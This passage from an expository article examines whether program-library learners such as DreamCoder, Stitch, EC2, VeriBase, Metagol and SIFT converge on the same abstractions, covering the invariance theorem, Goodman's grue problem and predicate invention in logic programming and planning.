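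These hardness results concern the worst cases, and many real collections of programs are easier. Stitch starts with a blank that fits anywhere and fills it in one piece at a time. In the three small arithmetic programs described earlier, "3 plus a blank" fits four places, which contain a total of 24 symbols. Filling in the blank can rule out some of those places but can't add new ones, and using an abstraction in a place can't save more symbols than that place contains. So no abstraction of the form "3 plus something" can save more than 24 symbols. If Stitch has already found an abstraction that saves more, it can skip all those of this form. This way, it learned up to ten abstractions from 200 drawing or building programs in an average of 0.2 to 77 seconds, depending on the kind of program.

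Stitch is guaranteed to find the best single abstraction for the programs as written, by its own weighted measure of program size and up to a chosen number of inputs. The one small exception is when an input has the same value in every use. Stitch then writes that value into the definition, which can slightly reduce compression if the input appears many times in the definition and the abstraction has few uses. Bowers and colleagues never saw this change which abstraction ranked first.

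The guarantee doesn't cover the library as a whole, because Stitch adds one abstraction at a time. For the six programs in the earlier example, any of the three helpers reduces the total from 24 symbols to 22, so a learner has no reason to prefer one. If it picks (a, b, _), it can then add (_, b, c) and reach 20. If it picks (_, b, _), the programs become shorter calls such as `(g a x)`, and naming the remaining repetition saves nothing. The learner then stops at 22, even though it made the best available choice at each step.

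Babble chooses several abstractions together, which can avoid this trap, but it has to discard most combinations and so can't guarantee finding the best one. It also generates candidates only by comparing pairs of expressions. Given `f(a + a)`, `f(a + c)` and `f(c + c)`, it never generates `f(x + y)`, the one pattern that fits all three.

The amount of search matters too. Bowers and colleagues ran DreamCoder on the functional programming exercises with different limits on how far it could rewrite each program:

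| Rewriting steps | Standard functions found |
|---|---|
| 1 | `map`, `zip_with` |
| 2 | `map`, `filter` |
| 3 | `map`, `filter`, `zip_with` |
| 4 | `map`, `filter`, `zip_with`, `fold`, `unfold` |

The four-step run took about two and a half days. With two steps, DreamCoder no longer learned `zip_with`, which combines two lists element by element. Extra search can therefore replace an abstraction as well as add one, so the same program learner can produce different libraries from the same exercises if one run has more time.

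Stitch was less sensitive to time, since stopping its search early would often have left the first abstraction it chose unchanged. Bowers and colleagues recorded when Stitch first found that abstraction. This happened within the first 1% of the search for three of eight sets of programs, and within the first 10% for seven of them.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The starting language affects the length of everything a learner writes, and so affects which library is shortest. A well-known theorem seems to limit this effect. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x in a language U, written K<sub>U</sub>(x), is the length of the shortest program in U that prints x. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

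|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the result independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. The exact statement requires languages that can run one another's programs without lengthening them by more than a fixed amount. Putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of any V program gives a U program that prints the same string. The shortest U program for a string can therefore exceed the shortest V program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives Lisp and Python as an example and notes that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings.

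The theorem concerns the length of the shortest descriptions, not the concepts in them, so it doesn't imply that learners with different starting languages will agree in the end. Suppose a learner can describe the same data with library P or library Q. In U, the description with P takes 1,000 bits and the one with Q takes 1,020. In V, they take 1,030 and 1,010. The shortest descriptions differ in length by only ten bits, but a learner that starts with U will build P and one that starts with V will build Q.

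The interpreter argument does show that the learners will agree when one library's description is sufficiently shorter than the other's. If P's description is shorter than Q's in U by more than the combined length of the two interpreters, it is also shorter in V, because each language can run the other's descriptions through an interpreter. If the gap keeps growing with more data, both learners will eventually prefer P.

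The amount of data needed may be very large. Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. But the 14-symbol program for doubling a list takes only about 60 bits if each symbol is one of 20. A difference of hundreds of bits could therefore easily decide which library is best for a few such programs. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on language a fundamental problem for short sequences. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) adds that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that the theorem doesn't give a rate at which the effect of the language fades.

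A designer can easily make a language that favours a particular outcome. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes an ordinary language changed only so that one very short program runs a particular long one. Whatever the long program prints becomes simple in the new language. A designer could likewise favour a particular library by making its functions primitives.

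### Green and grue

More data may never settle the choice between two languages if each has short definitions for the other's concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future date, a thing is "grue" if people first examine it before that date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue.

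The natural objection is that "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on where one starts:

```
grue?  = (λ (x) (if (early? x) (green? x) (blue? x)))
green? = (λ (x) (if (early? x) (grue? x) (bleen? x)))
```

`early?` tests whether people first examined the thing before the date. Each definition has seven symbols, which take about 30 bits if there are 20 symbols to choose from. A learner that starts with `green?` and `blue?` describes the emeralds as green, and one that starts with `grue?` and `bleen?` describes them as grue. The descriptions are equally short and fit all the data, and each learner could define the other's concept in one line. But the two learners make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after the date.

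Tasks from after the date could lead the two learners to the same concept despite their different starting languages. Suppose the second learner has to pick out green things from both periods. Writing the test out twice takes 14 symbols, while defining `green?` once and using it twice takes 11, so compression would now lead this learner to invent `green?`. The problem remains for any distinction that their tasks haven't yet tested, and someone can always define a new "grue" with a later date.

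Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, which people have already used in many successful predictions. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none. For program learners, this means preferring concepts that earlier users of the same language relied on. That could explain why learners with a common history agree, but not why learners with separate histories would.

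W. V. Quine's "Natural Kinds" (1969) proposes that people are born with a shared sense of similarity shaped by natural selection, because creatures that group things badly make poor predictions and tend to die before reproducing. But "green" and "grue" have fitted every past case equally well, so past predictive success can't explain why evolution favoured one over the other.

A better reason is the equipment needed to detect each property. A device that detects green needs only a light sensor, while one that detects grue also needs a clock or a record of when people first examined each thing. In the language of grue and bleen, the green detector's response changes at the date, but the device still needs no clock. So the symmetry between the two definitions doesn't extend to the equipment needed to apply them. This reply works well for colours but helps little with the choice between `fold`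 and `map`, which no sensor detects.

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others because things that share them are genuinely alike. If he was right, some starting languages suit the world better than others, and learners that begin with those languages would have a reason other than shared history to agree. But a learner can't tell from description length alone whether its primitives are the natural ones. Theorems on shared latent variables instead concern conditions under which the data would force two learners' concepts to match.

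People usually choose the starting language. Bowers and colleagues tested Stitch, and Cao and colleagues tested babble, on programs that DreamCoder had written and on the same collection of drawing programs. Any agreement between DreamCoder, Stitch and babble on those programs could therefore come from the shared primitives.

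## Library learners that rediscovered known functions

The best-known library-learning results come from DreamCoder, whose libraries have contained functions that programmers, mathematicians and physicists already used. Each of these rediscoveries is a match between a machine and people. They are limited evidence that the tasks favour these functions, because people chose DreamCoder's tasks and primitives and also picked which of its functions to write about.

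### How DreamCoder learns

DreamCoder cycles through three phases, which Ellis and colleagues call waking, abstraction and dreaming. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks. A neural network estimates from each task's examples which library functions the solution will need. The search tries the most probable programs first, and DreamCoder keeps up to five solutions to each task.

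In the abstraction phase, the system rewrites these solutions to expose shared structure, as in the `map` example, and adds the functions that most improve a score. In simplified form, the score of a library L is

P(L) × P(best program for task 1 | L) × P(best program for task 2 | L) × …

where the "best program" is the most probable rewriting of a solution to that task. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the description length of the library plus the programs.

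Ellis and colleagues make P(L) shrink by a fixed factor for every symbol in the library, and their choice of factor can determine what the system learns. In the `map` example, the two programs had 27 symbols without `map` and eight with it, and the definition took 12. If each library symbol counts λ times as much as a program symbol, adding `map` reduces the weighted total only when 12λ + 8 is less than 27, so λ must be below about 1.6. Two learners with identical solutions could therefore differ in whether they add `map` just because their designers chose different values of λ.

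The dreaming phase trains the network. DreamCoder usually has only 100 to 200 tasks, which is too few, so it makes up more. It assembles a random program from the library, runs it on inputs from the real tasks, and treats the results as a new task. The network then learns to predict the simplest program that solves it. Half of the training examples come from these "dreams" and half from solutions to real tasks.

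Each phase influences the others. A function that enters the library early becomes easy to use, so it appears in later solutions and in the dreams that train the network. The network then steers the search toward programs that contain that function. Two runs that differ slightly at the start could therefore become more different over time.

### The rediscoveries

In the list experiment, DreamCoder trained on 109 tasks with 15 examples each. The starting language already included `map`, `fold`, `length` and some arithmetic, such as a test for prime numbers. DreamCoder added about 20 functions, many of them built from earlier ones. It first learned `filter`, then used it to define the maximum of a list, and used the maximum to define the nth largest element. Its sorting program collects the nth largest element for each n in turn.

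The physics experiment used 60 laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for two American exams. DreamCoder received numerical examples of each law and had to find the formula. The starting language again had `map`, `fold` and arithmetic, but no operations on vectors. Ellis and colleagues report that the system learned 93% of the laws after eight cycles. It first built the basics of vector algebra, such as sums, inner products and norms (vector lengths). It then built patterns that several laws share, including an inverse-square schema that fits both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

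In a third experiment, DreamCoder started without `map` and `fold`. Its starting language was a small part of 1959 Lisp, with `if`, basic arithmetic, the primitives for taking lists apart and putting them together, and `recur`. The tasks were 20 exercises like those in introductory programming courses. Ellis and colleagues switched off the neural network because it could learn little from so few tasks. DreamCoder solved all 20 after about five days on 64 processors.

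Its library contained `fold`, `map`, `length` and `zip`, which combines two lists. It also contained `unfold`, which works in the opposite direction to `fold` and builds a list from a single value. `unfold` takes a starting value, a rule for getting the next value, a rule for turning each value into an element, and a test for when to stop. DreamCoder used it to define a counting function, shown here with plainer names:

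```
count-to = (λ (step start end)
   (unfold start (λ (u) (step u 1)) (λ (z) z) (= end)))

range    = (count-to + 0)
```

DreamCoder found `fold`, then `unfold`, and defined its other recursive functions in terms of these two. Functional programmers already knew this way of organising list functions as "origami programming".

### What the repeated runs leave out

The 93% in physics, or 56 of 60 laws, comes from the best of five runs. Ellis and colleagues give the average as 84.3%, so the other four runs must have averaged about 82%, or 49 laws. They say the "best" library is the one from the run that solved the most. That is a reasonable way to show what the system can do, but it leaves open whether the other four runs also invented the inverse-square schema. Their libraries could differ, because the best run solved about seven more laws and so had different programs to compress.

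In six other domains, including lists, drawing and text editing, Ellis and colleagues ran DreamCoder with five different seeds and plotted the average accuracy with its standard deviation. They also tracked each library's size and its depth, the number of layers of functions that call earlier functions. Deeper libraries were associated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79), and runs that used the neural network ended with deeper libraries than runs without it. The correlation pools every cycle of every run across the domains, so some of it may arise only because libraries deepen and accuracy rises as training goes on.

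Size and depth don't measure overlap, and neither DreamCoder paper compares the contents of the five libraries. No one else appears to have published such a comparison. A researcher who still had the libraries and solutions could make one without new training, using the two-way measure of savings described earlier.

The 1959 Lisp experiment offers even less to compare, because the papers present only one library from it. Its discovery of `fold` and `unfold` might also vary between runs, given how much the limit on rewriting affected DreamCoder in Bowers and colleagues' tests. However, turning off the network removes one source of randomness.

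### Different algorithms in one domain

*Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (2018), by Ellis, Morales and colleagues, provides a little more evidence about whether different algorithms agree. It describes EC2, the predecessor of DreamCoder. Like DreamCoder, EC2 alternates between solving tasks, compressing the solutions and training a network. The main difference is that EC2 looks for shared fragments in programs as written, without first rewriting them to bring out hidden similarities.

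EC2 learned 38 functions from half of a collection of 236 list tasks, and DreamCoder's list tasks came from the same collection. Both systems learned `filter` and the maximum of a list. EC2 also learned a function that its designers describe as testing whether a list contains a given element. In the notation used above, the three are:

```
filter   = (λ (p) (fold (λ (x kept)
              (if (p x) (join x kept) kept)) nil))

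maximum  = (fold (λ (x best) (if (> best x) best x)) 0)

contains = (λ (list k) (fold (λ (x found)
              (if found found (= k x))) (empty? list) list))
```

EC2's and DreamCoder's `maximum` functions match in behaviour but not in code, since EC2 built the function directly from `fold` while DreamCoder built it from `filter`. Even the behaviour needs checking, because EC2's version starts from 0 and keeps the larger number at each step, so it returns 0 instead of −1 for the list [−3 −1]. EC2's `contains` has to start from "false", but the starting language had no such constant, so the learned definition uses a test for whether the list is empty. That test is false for every non-empty list but true for an empty one, so the function returns true for any item when the list is empty. Tests that use only non-empty lists of non-negative numbers would miss both errors.

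The same research group built both systems and gave them nearly the same primitives, including `fold`, and both systems scored libraries in a similar way. Their agreement on `filter` and `maximum` is therefore weak evidence that list tasks in general favour these functions.

The two systems' libraries differed more when the starting language was poorer. Ellis and colleagues ran EC2 on the 20 exercises with the 1959 primitives, and it never found `fold` and `unfold`. Its 14 library functions were less general than DreamCoder's 11, and it couldn't solve the harder `zip` exercises. The tasks and starting language were the same, so the difference must come from the algorithms. The performance gap was smaller in physics, where EC2 solved an average of 81.1% of the laws over three runs, compared with DreamCoder's 84.3%.

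DreamCoder also differed from LibT5, its language-model variant. Eberhardinger and colleagues used both to imitate short stretches of play by a trained game-playing agent. In the maze, DreamCoder's library was deep, with one function that relied on seven earlier ones, while LibT5's was flatter and had many near-duplicates. In Space Invaders, however, LibT5 had the deeper library.

Since both systems extracted functions the same way, the maze libraries must have differed because the programs they came from did. Eberhardinger and colleagues suspect that the language model wrote many programs that behaved alike but looked different, and that the extraction method treated the variants as separate patterns. DreamCoder may also have learned from longer stretches of play than LibT5 did. Each system moved on to longer stretches only after it had imitated at least 10% of the current ones, and in the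 maze the search-based methods could imitate stretches almost twice as long as the language models could.

Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, change how DreamCoder chooses its functions. In the original system, the neural network affects the library only through the solutions that it helps to find. In their version, DreamDecompiler, the network also helps to decide which functions to add. One variant estimates how much easier a program would be to generate if the network got a fragment f for free:

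benefit = (number of times f appears × log q(f)) ÷ log q(program)

Here q is the probability the network gives to a piece of code. If it gives a whole program a probability of 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> and a fragment that appears once a probability of 1 in 2<sup>8</sup>, the benefit is 8/20, or 40%. A second network might give the fragment a higher probability, 1 in 2<sup>2</sup>, and the rest of the program the same probability as the first network does. The benefit would then be 2/14, or about 14%. The system averages these scores over the tasks and over the programs the network might write.

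Palmarini and colleagues report faster learning and better generalization than with the original method, especially when the system has found few solutions. But their approach violates a premise of the compression argument, that every learner seeks the shortest description. It also gives the random seed another way to influence the library, because two networks with different starting weights could rank the same fragments differently even if they learned from identical solutions.

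### How much the designers put in

A sceptic can attribute the rediscoveries to how people designed and interpreted the experiments, rather than to anything special about these functions. People who think in terms of `map` and `filter` wrote the exercises, supplied the primitives, and then recognised `map` and `filter` in the results.

The list tasks support this explanation. In one, the program must return the numbers in a list that are divisible by five, and in another, those greater than two. Besides the test itself, each solution needs seven symbols with `fold` but only one with `filter`, a saving of six. The definition above has nine symbols, so adding `filter` to the library shortens the total code once two tasks use it. Anyone who puts two such tasks in the training set and `fold` in the starting language may unintentionally give a compressing learner a reason to invent `filter`.

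DreamCoder had similar help in the physics experiment. It received vectors as lists of numbers, which suited its list functions, and worked in Planck units, which set constants such as the gravitational constant to 1. Without their constants, Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law have the same form, except that one uses two masses and the other two charges. Physicists had also already chosen the quantities that make the laws short. A learner that began with raw observations of falling objects and charged spheres would have had to discover mass and charge itself.

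Ellis and colleagues say that DreamCoder's training tasks should form a consistent domain, in which the same abstractions help with both easy and hard problems. A NIPS reviewer of their 2018 EC2 paper, then called *Learning Libraries of Subroutines for Neurally–Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, pointed out that the list primitives included `length`, which `fold` can easily define, and asked what would happen without it. In the 1959 Lisp experiment, DreamCoder reinvented both `length` and `fold`, which partly answers the question.

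That experiment is also the best reply to the sceptic. No one gave DreamCoder `fold`, and EC2 failed to find it with the same exercises and primitives, so they didn't make it inevitable. But this also weakens the case that learners will converge, because a learner also needs a sufficiently powerful way of rewriting programs. If the exercises and primitives had forced every learner to invent `fold`, the result would have been less impressive but the agreement would have been more reliable. The exercises still came from people who teach programming, and Lisp's primitives were already good for processing lists one element at a time, which is what `fold` does.

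Another reply is that nobody planned the repetition in the tasks. Ellis, Morales and colleagues say that they didn't generate EC2's list tasks from a hidden language of building blocks, so there was no predefined library for the system to recover. *AbstractBeam* (2024) goes further by applying a DreamCoder-style method to an existing set of list tasks that its makers hadn't designed to show repeated code. This weakens the objection that researchers chose tasks to suit library learning, but it doesn't remove the influence of the people who decided which list operations to include.

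EC2 learned 38 functions from lists, including `filter`, `maximum` and `contains`, but we can't tell from these three how many of the others would look familiar. DreamCoder's drawing library had functions for polygons, circles and spirals, but it also had ones that Ellis and colleagues labelled "s-curve" and "arc" and called less interpretable. A function in its maze library turns the agent left if a particular nearby cell holds a given object, and otherwise moves it forward. Programmers have no standard name for that, so it would not appear in a list of rediscoveries.

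Readers can also overlook a match. EC2 learned several functions for fitting curves, which its designers describe as templates for polynomials. If each r stands for a separate constant, the templates for polynomials of degree two, three and four are:

f₂(x) = r · x(x + r) + r

f₃(x) = x · f₂(x) + r

f₄(x) = x · f₃(x) + r

Apart from the position of the leading constant, this is Horner's method, the nested form mathematicians have long used to evaluate polynomials with few multiplications. The nested form also makes programs short, because each polynomial reuses the one before, so compression is a simple explanation for why the learner arrived at the same form.

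One way to avoid both kinds of error is to fix the human library in advance and count how many of its functions the learner finds, as Bowers and colleagues did with five standard list functions. Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman made a similar comparison in *Peano* (2022), using five sections of beginning algebra from Khan Academy. Their system learned to solve equations and turned recurring sequences of steps into reusable "tactics". It received the problems in random order, but its tactics implied an order for learning them that agreed significantly with the order in Khan Academy's curriculum. Because the curriculum already existed, the researchers couldn't adjust it to fit the results. But the problems also came from that curriculum, and some of the agreement probably arises because longer problems contain the steps of shorter ones.

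Ellis and colleagues don't recommend starting from almost nothing. They built in control flow, types and general list functions because they knew these would be useful, and they note that learning the origami functions alone took about a year of processor time. This is a reasonable way to build a capable system, but it means that, as evidence of convergence, most of DreamCoder's rediscoveries show what a compressing learner adds to a foundation that people chose.

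### Libraries written by language models

Language models can write useful-looking functions much faster than DreamCoder can find them, but a function belongs in a library only if it is worth reusing. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined reuse in LEGO-Prover, which stores verified lemmas, and TroVE, which has a language model build a collection of Python functions. Both had reportedly improved results on mathematical problems. They found that the systems hardly ever reused what they stored, and that the gains seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and from choosing answers on which several attempts agreed. *VeriBase* cites a 2025 follow-up in which LEGO-Prover showed limited reuse and no measurable improvement after controlling for computing budget.

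Libraries like these provide little evidence about convergence. A lemma used only once saves less length than its definition adds, so its presence doesn't show that it suits the tasks. If two such systems stored the same lemma, the reason might only be that their language models tend to write it.

VeriBase shows that language models can build libraries that get more use. It works on programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. A language model first solves a set of tasks, then splits the solutions into smaller functions and theorems and generalizes them. For example, one function inserted a number into a list according to its last digit, and the model generalized it to order elements by any property. VeriBase then keeps only the candidates for which similar ones appear in at least three tasks, and merges those that overlap. From 4,191 programming tasks, it built a library of 1,609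 definitions and 3,239 theorems.

With this library, the average success rate on three sets of new tasks rose from 63.0% to 73.0%. Adding smaller libraries built for each set raised it to 78.5%. Of the 661 successful solutions from this last condition, 117 explicitly used code from the libraries and 173 used theorems, with 83 using a piece of code together with theorems about it. At most 207 solutions, or 31%, therefore named anything from the libraries. Actual reuse could be higher, because the count left out abbreviated names and theorems that Lean's automated proof tools applied without naming them. This is still far more reuse than Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found.

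Merging seems to matter a great deal. The researchers tried several versions of the library on 100 competitive-programming problems:

| Library | Definitions and theorems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69 |
| Original solutions, searchable | 37,603 | 72 |
| Without generalizing | 9,964 | 71 |
| Without merging | 17,145 | 65 |
| Full version | 5,940 | 85 |

The version without merging was almost three times as large as the full one and solved 20 fewer problems. Like LibT5's maze library, it had many overlapping functions. Whether a system merges near-duplicates could also affect how similar two libraries look. For example, VeriBase had a candidate function that listed the numbers from 0 to n, but its library already had one that listed the numbers from any start to any end. It kept only the more general function, while a learner without merging would have kept both.

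*VeriBase* also compares its library with human-written lemmas. The researchers took 100 proof tasks from existing software projects and removed the supporting lemmas people had written for them. Using the language model GLM 5.2, the system solved 62% of the tasks without these lemmas, 81% with a library it had built from other tasks in the same collection, and 84% with the original human lemmas. *VeriBase* takes this as a sign that its library is comparable in quality to the human lemmas, but the experiment compared only success rates. Testing whether VeriBase rediscovered the human lemmas would require checking how many of them follow in a few steps from its own.

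## Predicate invention in logic programming and planning

DreamCoder and similar systems look for shared structure in programs they have already found. A learner of logic programs can also invent a predicate while still solving its first task, either because the predicate shortens the solution or because no solution exists without it. Research on planning has produced theorems about when a learner will recover the predicates underlying its data.

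### Necessary and useful inventions

Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, give a formal definition. A learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E<sup>+</sup> and negative examples E<sup>−</sup>, and chooses a hypothesis H from a set of permitted programs. If ps(P) is the set of predicate symbols in a program P, then H contains an invented predicate when

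ps(H) \ ps(B ∪ E<sup>+</sup> ∪ E<sup>−</sup>) ≠ ∅

In words, H uses at least one symbol that appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge. Invention is *necessary* if no permitted program solves the task without it, and *useful* if some solution with an invented predicate is smaller than every solution without one. Cropper and Morel measure size in literals, the individual relational statements in a program.

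In the grandparent example, inventing "parent" is useful because it cuts the program from 12 literals to seven. But "child" is just as good:

```
inv(X,Y) :- father(Y,X).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(Y,X).
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(Y,X), inv(Z,Y).
```

This program also has seven literals, so two learners that minimize literals can invent different predicates with the same content.

Whether a learner needs to invent a predicate depends on which programs it may write. Cropper and Morel set a task in which a robot must move 24 steps to the right, using an action that moves it one step. They allowed at most five literals in the body of a rule, so no single rule could cover all 24 steps and the learner had to invent a predicate. With a limit of 24, one rule would have been enough, and invention would have been useful but not necessary.

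Sometimes invention is necessary because of the logic itself. Cerna and Cropper (2024), in *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention*, use the game Zendo, in which players guess a hidden rule about structures made of coloured pieces. Most learners of logic programs can express "there is a red cone" but not "all the cones are red". Cerna and Cropper's system, NOPI, gets around this by inventing a predicate and negating it:

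```
f(S)    :- scene(S), not inv1(S).
inv1(S) :- cone(S,P), not red(P).
```

The invented predicate, `inv1`, means "some cone is not red". The target is true of a scene exactly when `inv1` is false, so any learner that writes its first rule this way must invent a predicate that is true of the same scenes.

### What each method fixes in advance

Early systems struggled with predicate invention because there were too many possible predicates to choose from. Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016), in *Theory reconstruction*, note that methods based on similarities or differences between formulas tended to produce many useless predicates. Later methods restrict the choice, and each restriction favours certain inventions.

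Metagol uses templates called metarules, which a person supplies. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, give the "chain" template as an example:

P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B)

Metagol fills in P, Q and R with predicates, and it can invent a new one when the existing ones aren't enough. To drop the first four elements of a list, it invents a predicate that drops two elements, then applies that predicate twice. With only this template, every predicate it invents applies one relation and then another. If the templates don't suit the task, Metagol may find no solution.

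Cropper and Morel's system, POPPI, needs no templates. It learns from failures: it generates a program, tests it, and uses any mistake to rule out other programs. If a program misses a positive example, every more specific program will miss it too, and if it accepts a negative example, every more general program will also accept it. Users still limit the number of variables, literals and rules. POPPI tries smaller programs first, so the predicates it invents are those that reduce the number of literals.

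Other methods invent predicates before they have a particular task to solve. Cropper and colleagues describe CUR<sup>2</sup>LED, which groups similar objects and relations and turns each group into a predicate. It uses several measures of similarity because different measures suit different tasks. Cropper and colleagues also describe ALPs, which learn one logic program that encodes the data in terms of invented predicates and another that reconstructs the data from them.

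Dumančić and colleagues had proposed a version of this encoding idea in 2016. Their example uses facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom. One invented predicate is true of people who smoke and have cancer, and another links a smoker to a friend. The learner looks for predicates that preserve patterns in the data and score well on a quality measure such as compression. Without that measure, it could copy the original predicates under new names. A person chooses which kinds of pattern to preserve, and Dumančić and colleagues acknowledge that this choice strongly influences what the learner invents.

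Higher-order abstractions, such as `map`, take another predicate as an input. Cropper and colleagues give a version of Metagol `map` as background knowledge and the task of removing the last element of every list in a list of lists. Metagol invents a predicate that removes the last element of one list, then passes it to `map`. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) also sketches how a learner might invent `map` itself. The sketched predicate has the same recursive structure as DreamCoder's `map`. Hocquette, Dumančić and Cropper later automated such discoveries in *Learning Logic Programs by Discovering Higher-Order Abstractions* (2023), with a system that compresses logic programs by looking for abstractions like `map`, `filter` and `fold`. The earlier points about ties and limited search apply to this system too, because it aims for compression.

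Systems that learn many tasks also need a rule for which predicates to keep. Cropper and colleagues describe one extension of Metagol that saves every predicate it invents and another, Forgetgol, that discards some to keep its search manageable. Two learners could therefore invent the same predicates but end up with different libraries.

### Different inventions for the same task

Cropper and Morel's robot experiment shows two methods at work on one task. With plainer names for the predicates, these are the two systems' programs for moving 16 steps to the right:

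```
Metagol, 12 literals:
move16(X,Y) :- move8(X,Z), move8(Z,Y).
move8(X,Y)  :- move4(X,Z), move4(Z,Y).
move4(X,Y)  :- move2(X,Z), move2(Z,Y).
move2(X,Y)  :- right(X,Z), right(Z,Y).

POPPI, 10 literals:
move16(X,Y) :- move4(X,P), move4(P,Q), move4(Q,R), move4(R,Y).
move4(X,Y)  :- right(X,P), right(P,Q), right(Q,R), right(R,Y).
```

Metagol invented moves of eight, four and two steps, while POPPI invented only the four-step move. The Dice–Sørensen index of their overlap is 0.5. The difference comes from Metagol's templates, which allow at most two literals in the body of a rule.

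Two learners without templates might still invent different moves. For 16 steps, the shortest program has ten literals, and leaving recursion aside, only the four-step move achieves this (with its arguments in either order). For 20 steps, another of the tasks, a learner can use a five-step move four times or a four-step move five times. Both programs have 11 literals, the minimum, so learners with the same scoring rule could choose differently depending on how they break the tie.

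Cropper and Morel measured learning times and accuracy, not whether the systems' inventions matched. They also note that few papers had evaluated predicate invention experimentally, and none systematically. Planning research allows a better comparison because several methods have learned predicates for the same standard problems.

### Recovering a hidden planning domain

A planning domain describes what actions do. In Blocksworld, for example, an agent stacks blocks on a table. The usual description has three predicates that actions can change: a block is clear (nothing is on it), a block is on the table, and one block is on another. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. STRIPS is a standard language for writing such descriptions.

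Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, asked whether a program could work out a symbolic description of a planning problem from a graph of its states and actions. Each node in the graph is a state, and each arrow is an action labeled with its type. The graph gives no information about what is true in any state. The program searches for objects, predicates and actions that would produce exactly this graph.

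Many descriptions can produce the same graph. Bonet and Geffner tried a random tenth of the possible settings for the numbers of actions, predicates, objects and arguments. For a robot moving on a small grid with four action labels, 229 settings gave a description that fitted the graph. Of these descriptions, 78 also worked on test problems and 141 failed; the other ten tests ran out of time or memory. One working description recorded one coordinate in the usual way, with a single true statement for the current position. It recorded the other coordinate by the number of statements that were true.

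For Blocksworld, seven descriptions passed the tests. One that Bonet and Geffner picked at random had two changeable predicates instead of three. The first means "not clear". The second, called `odd` here, combines two ideas: `odd(X,X)` means that X is not on the table, and `odd(X,Y)` means that X is not on Y when they are different blocks. No person would be likely to choose this predicate, but the usual ones are easy to define from it:

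```
clear(X)   :- not nclear(X).
ontable(X) :- not odd(X,X).
on(X,Y)    :- X ≠ Y, not odd(X,Y).
```

The reverse definitions are equally short, so each set of predicates can be defined in terms of the other. If we compared the predicates one at a time, only "clear" would match, and only if we ignored the negation.

Bonet and Geffner prove that, for given settings, the solutions to their encoding are exactly, up to renaming, the descriptions that produce the input graphs and use every possible action at least once. The theorem guarantees that a hidden description with those settings is among the solutions, but not that it is the only one.

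A preference for simplicity can narrow the choice. In *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) prefer solutions whose actions have the fewest arguments in total, and break ties by the fewest total arguments of the changeable predicates. They note that they need such a preference because the graphs don't logically imply the chosen description. The human version won't always rank first. The three usual Blocksworld predicates have four arguments in total and the two stranger ones have three, so if the actions tied, the stranger pair would rank higher.

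### When the data determine the predicates

The SIFT algorithm in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) instead learns from sequences of actions, each listed with the objects involved, such as "pick up package 1 in cell c". It receives no information about what is true in a state.

SIFT tests every possible predicate of a certain form, defined by its number of arguments and the actions that change it. Suppose an agent picks up a package, moves, drops the package and picks it up again. One candidate is a property of packages that changes only when the agent picks them up or drops them. This fits the sequence, because picking up can make the property true and dropping can make it false. Another candidate changes only when the agent picks packages up. SIFT rejects this one because picking up would have to make the property true twice in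 a row, and the algorithm assumes that an action's effects always change something.

The main theorem needs two definitions. An *extended trace* is a sequence of actions together with any information that certain points in the sequences are the same state. A candidate is *valid* if it belongs to the maximal description of the hidden domain, which combines all the STRIPS descriptions that allow the same sequences and state graphs. The theorem applies to any hidden STRIPS domain whose effects always change something:

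Some finite set of extended traces is consistent with every valid candidate and no invalid one. The domain learned from those traces is equivalent to the hidden domain.

Two learners that run SIFT on enough data from the same domain must therefore end with the same predicates, apart from their names and which truth value counts as "true". But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and Gösgens and colleagues suspect that checking whether the data is sufficient for an arbitrary domain may be undecidable.

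Experiments with SIFT suggest that a few sequences are often enough. They covered 14 domains, with 25 random samples of five sequences for each. In 12 domains, SIFT kept the same average number of predicates, to one decimal place, as it did when given the complete state graph. More data can only rule out more candidates, so equal numbers almost certainly mean that the predicates were the same. Within each domain, the runs used the same algorithm and differed only in the sequences sampled.

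The exceptions were Grid, where an agent opens locked cells, and Sokoban, where it pushes boxes. In Grid, SIFT kept an average of 29.7 predicates instead of seven, and none of the learned domains passed the tests. In a plain sequence, each locked cell is opened from only one side, so the sequence doesn't show that opening the cell from another side leads to the same state. When the researchers added information about which states were the same, SIFT kept seven predicates and passed every test.

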